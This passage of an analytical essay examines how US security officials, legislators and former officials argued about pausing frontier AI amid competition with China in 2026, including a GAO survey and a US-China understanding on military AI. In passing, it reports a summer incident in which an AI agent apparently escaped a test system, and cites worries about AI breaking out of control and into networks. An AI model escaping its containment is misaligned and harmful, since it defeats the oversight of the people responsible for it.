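| Stanley | September 23 | "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach"; America is ahead and will stay ahead | Any technology carries risks | Using AI to help American troops is right |
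| Clayton | September 30 | Stepping back while others continue is poor strategy | Existing laws and agencies can deal with harms | Government can promote AI and safety together, as it did with aviation |
| Clayton | October 3 | Coming second would increase the risks from adversaries | Being first would help America deal with the risks | America should address the risks for its people |
| Clayton | October 13–16 | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant ability | AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks | Winning is a "national security prerogative," and America must lead responsibly |

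Stanley's remarks come from MeriTalk. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports what Clayton told the Journal. His October 13 and 16 remarks appear in Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, and in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

The sample is small, and reporters chose which remarks to quote. All four men serve in the Trump administration, three of them at the Pentagon. None is a uniformed commander, so the table provides little evidence of what generals and admirals think.

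### How the officials argued

China was less central to these answers than the usual account of the debate suggests. Michael reportedly answered that people exaggerate the danger of AI. That judgment may be sincere, but it is about AI rather than China, and an official who held it would oppose a pause even if China had no laboratories. However, Michael was replying to a warning about extinction, so he may have left China out simply to stay on the subject.

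In the remarks reporters quoted, none of the officials estimated how long the American lead was or how likely a serious accident might be, or said what evidence would change his mind. Interviews and conference panels leave little room for numbers, and Clayton at least may have given Trump more careful estimates in private. But the public statements don't show that the officials' position is a strategic judgment, because they would have to be willing to revise it.

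Stanley's claim that America is ahead and will stay ahead is in tension with his warning. If the lead is that secure, a modest slowdown would do less harm than he implied. He could reply that the lead is secure only because American companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. He also praised GenAI.mil, which has little to do with whether laboratories should build more powerful models.

Clayton came closest to comparing the danger of falling behind with the danger of the technology itself. He argued that being first would help America deal with both. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where a head start lets a country repair its own networks. It is less persuasive for a loss of control, because the laboratory that builds the most capable system faces that danger first, without others' experience to learn from.

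Clayton's comparison with aviation supports a stronger policy than the one he defended. Regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. In 1996, after a fatal crash led critics to say that promoting air travel conflicted with safety, Congress removed promotion from the aviation regulator's duties. The consumer-protection and product-liability laws Clayton mentioned mostly compensate people after something has gone wrong.

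Clayton's remark about a "national security prerogative" came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. Clayton treated the case as a reason to win the race, although he did not say any government was behind it. If the allegation is true, it is a better argument for guarding the laboratories than for moving faster. A rival that can steal a new method soon after its discovery also gains from American speed, which makes being first less valuable.

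### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

"Unilateral disarmament" is a fair description of a pause that binds only American companies. Sanders's bill would come close to such a pause if Congress passed it and no agreement with China followed. The phrase doesn't fit the employees' letter, whose signers asked for an international effort, citing the pressure on each country.

Amodei's plan is harder to classify. Its first two steps apply to companies in democratic countries, so they could take effect while China continued at full speed. But he accepted that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he wanted tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and an end to the copying of American models through distillation. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work before models reached critical levels of ability.

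A calculation shows why he needs those conditions. Suppose American laboratories would reach some critical level in 24 months at their normal pace, and China, which is six months behind and keeps its own pace, would reach it in 30. If the Americans take 36 months instead, they gain a year, but China gets there six months before them. However they spread out the slowdown, they can gain at most six months and still arrive no later than China.

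A longer delay would require Chinese cooperation or something that slows China as well. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic says America's lead would be about 18 months without copying. If he is right, and someone found a way to stop the copying, America could eventually delay for a year by itself without losing its lead. But his figure can't be tested, and he works for the company whose chief executive is proposing the delay. Given current estimates of the lead, Stanley's objection is a good argument against a long slowdown by America alone.

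The reported answers do not rebut the case for a joint slowdown. To do that, an official would have to argue that China would refuse or cheat, and none is reported to have done so. Some evidence supported that argument. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers" and keep an American monopoly. But the newspaper was reacting to a company executive who wanted to restrict China's chips, so its hostility is weaker evidence of how Beijing would respond to a US government offer of equal limits on both sides.

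Washington was not offering a joint slowdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that Trump planned to discuss AI with Xi but had not explained his objectives. On September 29, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Because Trump had largely ruled out a joint slowdown, an official who ignored the possibility may have been describing his policy accurately.

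### Each official's stake

The Air Force has plenty to gain from autonomous weapons. In a speech the same week, Meink said the service wanted at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which would take over many missions from manned fighters, and 500 units of a cheaper unmanned design by 2032 (ExecutiveGov, *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*). A freeze on military AI would directly threaten these plans, but a pause in frontier models probably would not. Népszava's article treats the two as one, and a service secretary has little reason to separate them if he expects the public to combine them too.

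Michael and Stanley had both worked in the technology industry, and the Pentagon wants to show that its AI programs are succeeding. A pause at private laboratories would not cost either man his budget, but admitting that frontier AI might be too dangerous to build at full speed would make it harder to keep telling three million employees to use it every day.

Clayton is a useful comparison because his office does not buy drones or run a chatbot platform for the military. He is a corporate lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later chaired the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. He was sworn in as intelligence director on August 3, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* He rejected a pause eight weeks later, too soon for a career in intelligence to have shaped his opinion.

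Clayton's agreement with the Pentagon officials counts against the idea that officials take positions that serve their own offices. Strategic judgment could explain the agreement, since people who have read the same intelligence should mostly agree, but political direction could explain it equally well. Clayton may also have had a personal incentive. Trump had said in September that he would create an AI force and appoint someone to coordinate policy, so an official who hoped for that job had a reason to sound like the president. It is not known whether Clayton hoped for it.

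### Were serving officials free to disagree?

Before most of these officials spoke, Trump had called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that American restrictions would help China. A Pentagon official who publicly supported Amodei would have contradicted the president during a dispute in which the Pentagon was still treating Amodei's company as a security risk. The lack of public dissent is therefore very weak evidence that officials privately agreed.

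Stanley's reasons closely matched Trump's, as MeriTalk pointed out. But political direction can't be the whole explanation, because Pentagon leaders also refused a pause under Biden. In the spring of 2023, an open letter asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful models for six months. That May, John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that some people wanted to pause for six months, and answered, "No" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

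Sherman's answer shows that the department's opposition is older than Trump's second term, but not that the department would defy a president who wanted a slowdown. Biden regulated AI more than Trump has, but he never asked the laboratories to pause, so Sherman was not contradicting him. Because no president has yet favored a pause, it is hard to tell whether officials oppose restraint out of conviction or because every president they served opposed it too.

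### Former officials

Former officials can speak more freely, though many now work for companies with a stake in whether AI development slows down. Their views vary more than those of serving officials.

Some former security officials support limits on AI. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that far exceeds humans. More than 50,000 people endorsed it, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, which called them a bipartisan coalition. They included Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Such a ban could still let laboratories build somewhat better versions of current models, and the signatures don't show how carefully Mullen and Rice weighed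 the risk from China. But both had spent years reading intelligence about China, and neither had to follow a president's policy when they signed.

Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, has questioned whether the competition with China is an arms race. His doubt removes one argument against restraint, but it is not an endorsement of a pause. Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who worked on national security in government before joining Anthropic and OpenAI, take Chinese competition seriously. Both companies say the industry needs to be able to pace development.

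Eric Schmidt is the most surprising case, given his investments in AI. He and his coauthors argued against a crash program in a 2025 paper, expecting the threat of sabotage to deter every country from building a superintelligent system. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that experts at the research organization RAND called the assumptions optimistic, partly because developers can spread the work across many data centers, leaving saboteurs no single obvious target. If RAND's experts are right, deterrence is a poor substitute for a verifiable agreement.

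Other former officials spoke about the military's use of AI, not the pace of its development. In July, Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under Biden, compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). In February, a former general complained that the Pentagon was painting a "bullseye" on Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Neither remark shows whether the speaker supported a slowdown, because Kendall could want more AI in combat and still favor slower frontier development, and the general could object to the treatment of one supplier and still oppose any pause.

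The former officials who support limits are a small, self-selected group, so their views don't show what most of their colleagues think. But they have long experience of national security, some have no obvious financial interest in AI, and they still want limits despite the competition with China. An official who says that China leaves no choice is therefore overstating how much the experts agree.

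### Legislators on the defense committees

Members of Congress see some of the same intelligence as the agencies but answer to voters. Republican Senator Tommy Tuberville, a member of the Armed Services Committee, compared AI to the early internet and thought its benefits should outweigh any calls to restrict it. He expected it to strengthen the military, help manufacturing and root out fraud in the defense budget, according to Semafor's *Debatable*. He said this in February, months before the employees' letter, and most of his reasons did not concern China.

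Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal, from the same committee, responded to the Pentagon's position in September. He said an AI system that escapes control and breaks into networks is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to anyone else. In his view, the Pentagon is very good at assessing risks but had avoided its responsibility to assess this one. He was asking it to take the danger seriously, which is a smaller request than a pause.

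The two senators sit on the same committee and oversee the same weapons and budgets, so their disagreement more likely comes from party or personal outlook than from the committee's interests. The demands for a full pause came from Sanders and legislators such as Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat. People in both parties were worried, but Republicans who supported restraint had to disagree with their own president.

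### What a survey of project officials found

Anonymous surveys could reveal views that officials won't express in public. The Government Accountability Office published a small one on October 14. Its auditors questioned 10 officials, each involved in building a different Pentagon AI project. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and the 10 included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results.

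| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

The survey covered the officials' own projects, so it can't show whether they want to slow frontier AI. Ten people are also far too few to represent the department. Finding risks can reflect careful work, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Paul Lushenko's 2023 survey of officers at the war colleges did not cover support for slowing frontier AI either.

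Most of the officials told the auditors that their teams had identified risks. In their reported remarks in September, Pentagon leaders mentioned the dangers of AI only in general terms. The auditors also found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions and was unlikely to hire more. That is hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's hope that the department would lead in assessing risk.

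To test the influence of political direction, a survey would have to ask officers anonymously whether they would support a pause by America alone and whether they would support one that China verifiably joined. If far more officers supported the joint pause, that would suggest that concern about China drives their position. If they rejected both about equally, that concern would be a poor explanation.

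### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body to coordinate federal AI policy. He had floated the idea two weeks earlier in a post promising to "cherish" AI and "watch over it" (Graham, 2026, *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry*). Clayton chairs the force. Its other leaders include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, who came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

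The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027. Its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, also covers how companies report hacks and other incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. But Trump told the force to ensure that America keeps leading the world in AI, and its duties under the charter include preventing overregulation. As with the AI commission that Congress created in 2018, the assignment largely settles the question of speed before the study begins.

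After the group's first meeting on October 15, Clayton said that a presidential science council would study the risks with the help of experts, including Nobel laureates. The council's leader, David Sacks, had opposed a government safety review in May. Other committees would work on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Better incident reporting could supply some of the evidence about accidents that the debate has lacked.

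The force also changes who would take the blame for an AI accident. Before October, no intelligence chief was clearly responsible for accidents at private laboratories. Clayton now chairs the body that assesses the government's response to them, so a catastrophe would reflect badly on him. If blame shapes what officials say, we would expect him to have warned more about the technology after his appointment than before.

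His remarks shifted slightly in that direction. On September 30 he said existing laws could deal with harms from AI, while on October 16 he talked about hackers threatening water, electricity and communications, and about the misuse of open models. But CNBC's questions had also changed, since the second interview followed an espionage case. He had also already spoken of promoting safety in the first interview. His warnings were still mainly about what adversaries might do with AI, and he did not soften his opposition to a slower pace in either interview.

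### Responses to the summer's incidents

The Hugging Face attack was new evidence about the danger of AI agents, and it led Altman and Amodei to speak more openly about slowing down. Among officials, the attack seems to have affected policy on finished models more than opinions about the pace of development. In August, the administration told laboratories that it would review new models before release. In September, Michael still attributed the public's fears to a "doom loop," and Stanley acknowledged only that every technology carries risks.

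An official could reasonably respond that better isolation of test systems might prevent another escape without slowing research, and that a review before release would catch some dangerous abilities. Neither measure addresses Amodei's concern that AI systems will soon speed up their own development, because that would happen inside the laboratories before a model reaches the reviewers. The officials may have thought this unlikely, but they did not discuss it in the remarks that reporters quoted.

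The incidents also gave the laboratories' employees, who had seen the systems' behavior up close, reasons to speak that security officials did not have. Many of the employees own shares that could lose value if progress slowed, so their request is fairly good evidence of sincere concern. Their leaders' motives are less clear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their position against smaller rivals. Altman said that any such arrangement must not look like collusion. The employees know much more than most security officials about how a frontier model might escape control, but no more than other outsiders about what the Chinese military is planning.

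Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed principles for legislation, so the question will probably return to Congress.

### The November understanding on military AI

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in China that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. VOA also reported that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. The only public account therefore comes from Bessent, who doesn't work for a security agency.

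Such an agreement limits how armed forces use AI but doesn't restrain laboratories from building frontier models. It also requires little of the United States on paper, and American leaders were talking about human control well before the meeting with Xi. Trump's June memo already held commanders accountable for their people's use of AI, and in May Vice President JD Vance had told Air Force Academy graduates not to "submit" to it (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). Around the same time, *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) found similar worries within the armed forces.

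"Involved" is a vague term. It could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who launches a drone that chooses its own target an hour later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, welcomed the understanding but told VOA that governments must define which decisions humans will make. Otherwise, he said, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He added that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to limit the time humans spend on each decision.

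If both governments took the promise literally, it would rule out fully autonomous weapons. These were one of the two uses of Claude that Anthropic had refused to allow, and the Pentagon had banned the company rather than accept a supplier's limit. Pentagon leaders could say that a president may accept limits that a company has no right to impose. That argument is consistent with their position, but it means that they objected to who set the limit, and that competition with China did not require them to reject the limit itself.

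The understanding also weakens the claim that agreement with China on AI is impossible, but only slightly, because neither side has to prove that it is complying. Trump's language about AI in general barely changed. At a November summit in Shenzhen he said, much as he had in September, that AI was something to watch and to "cherish," and his government continued to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" it.
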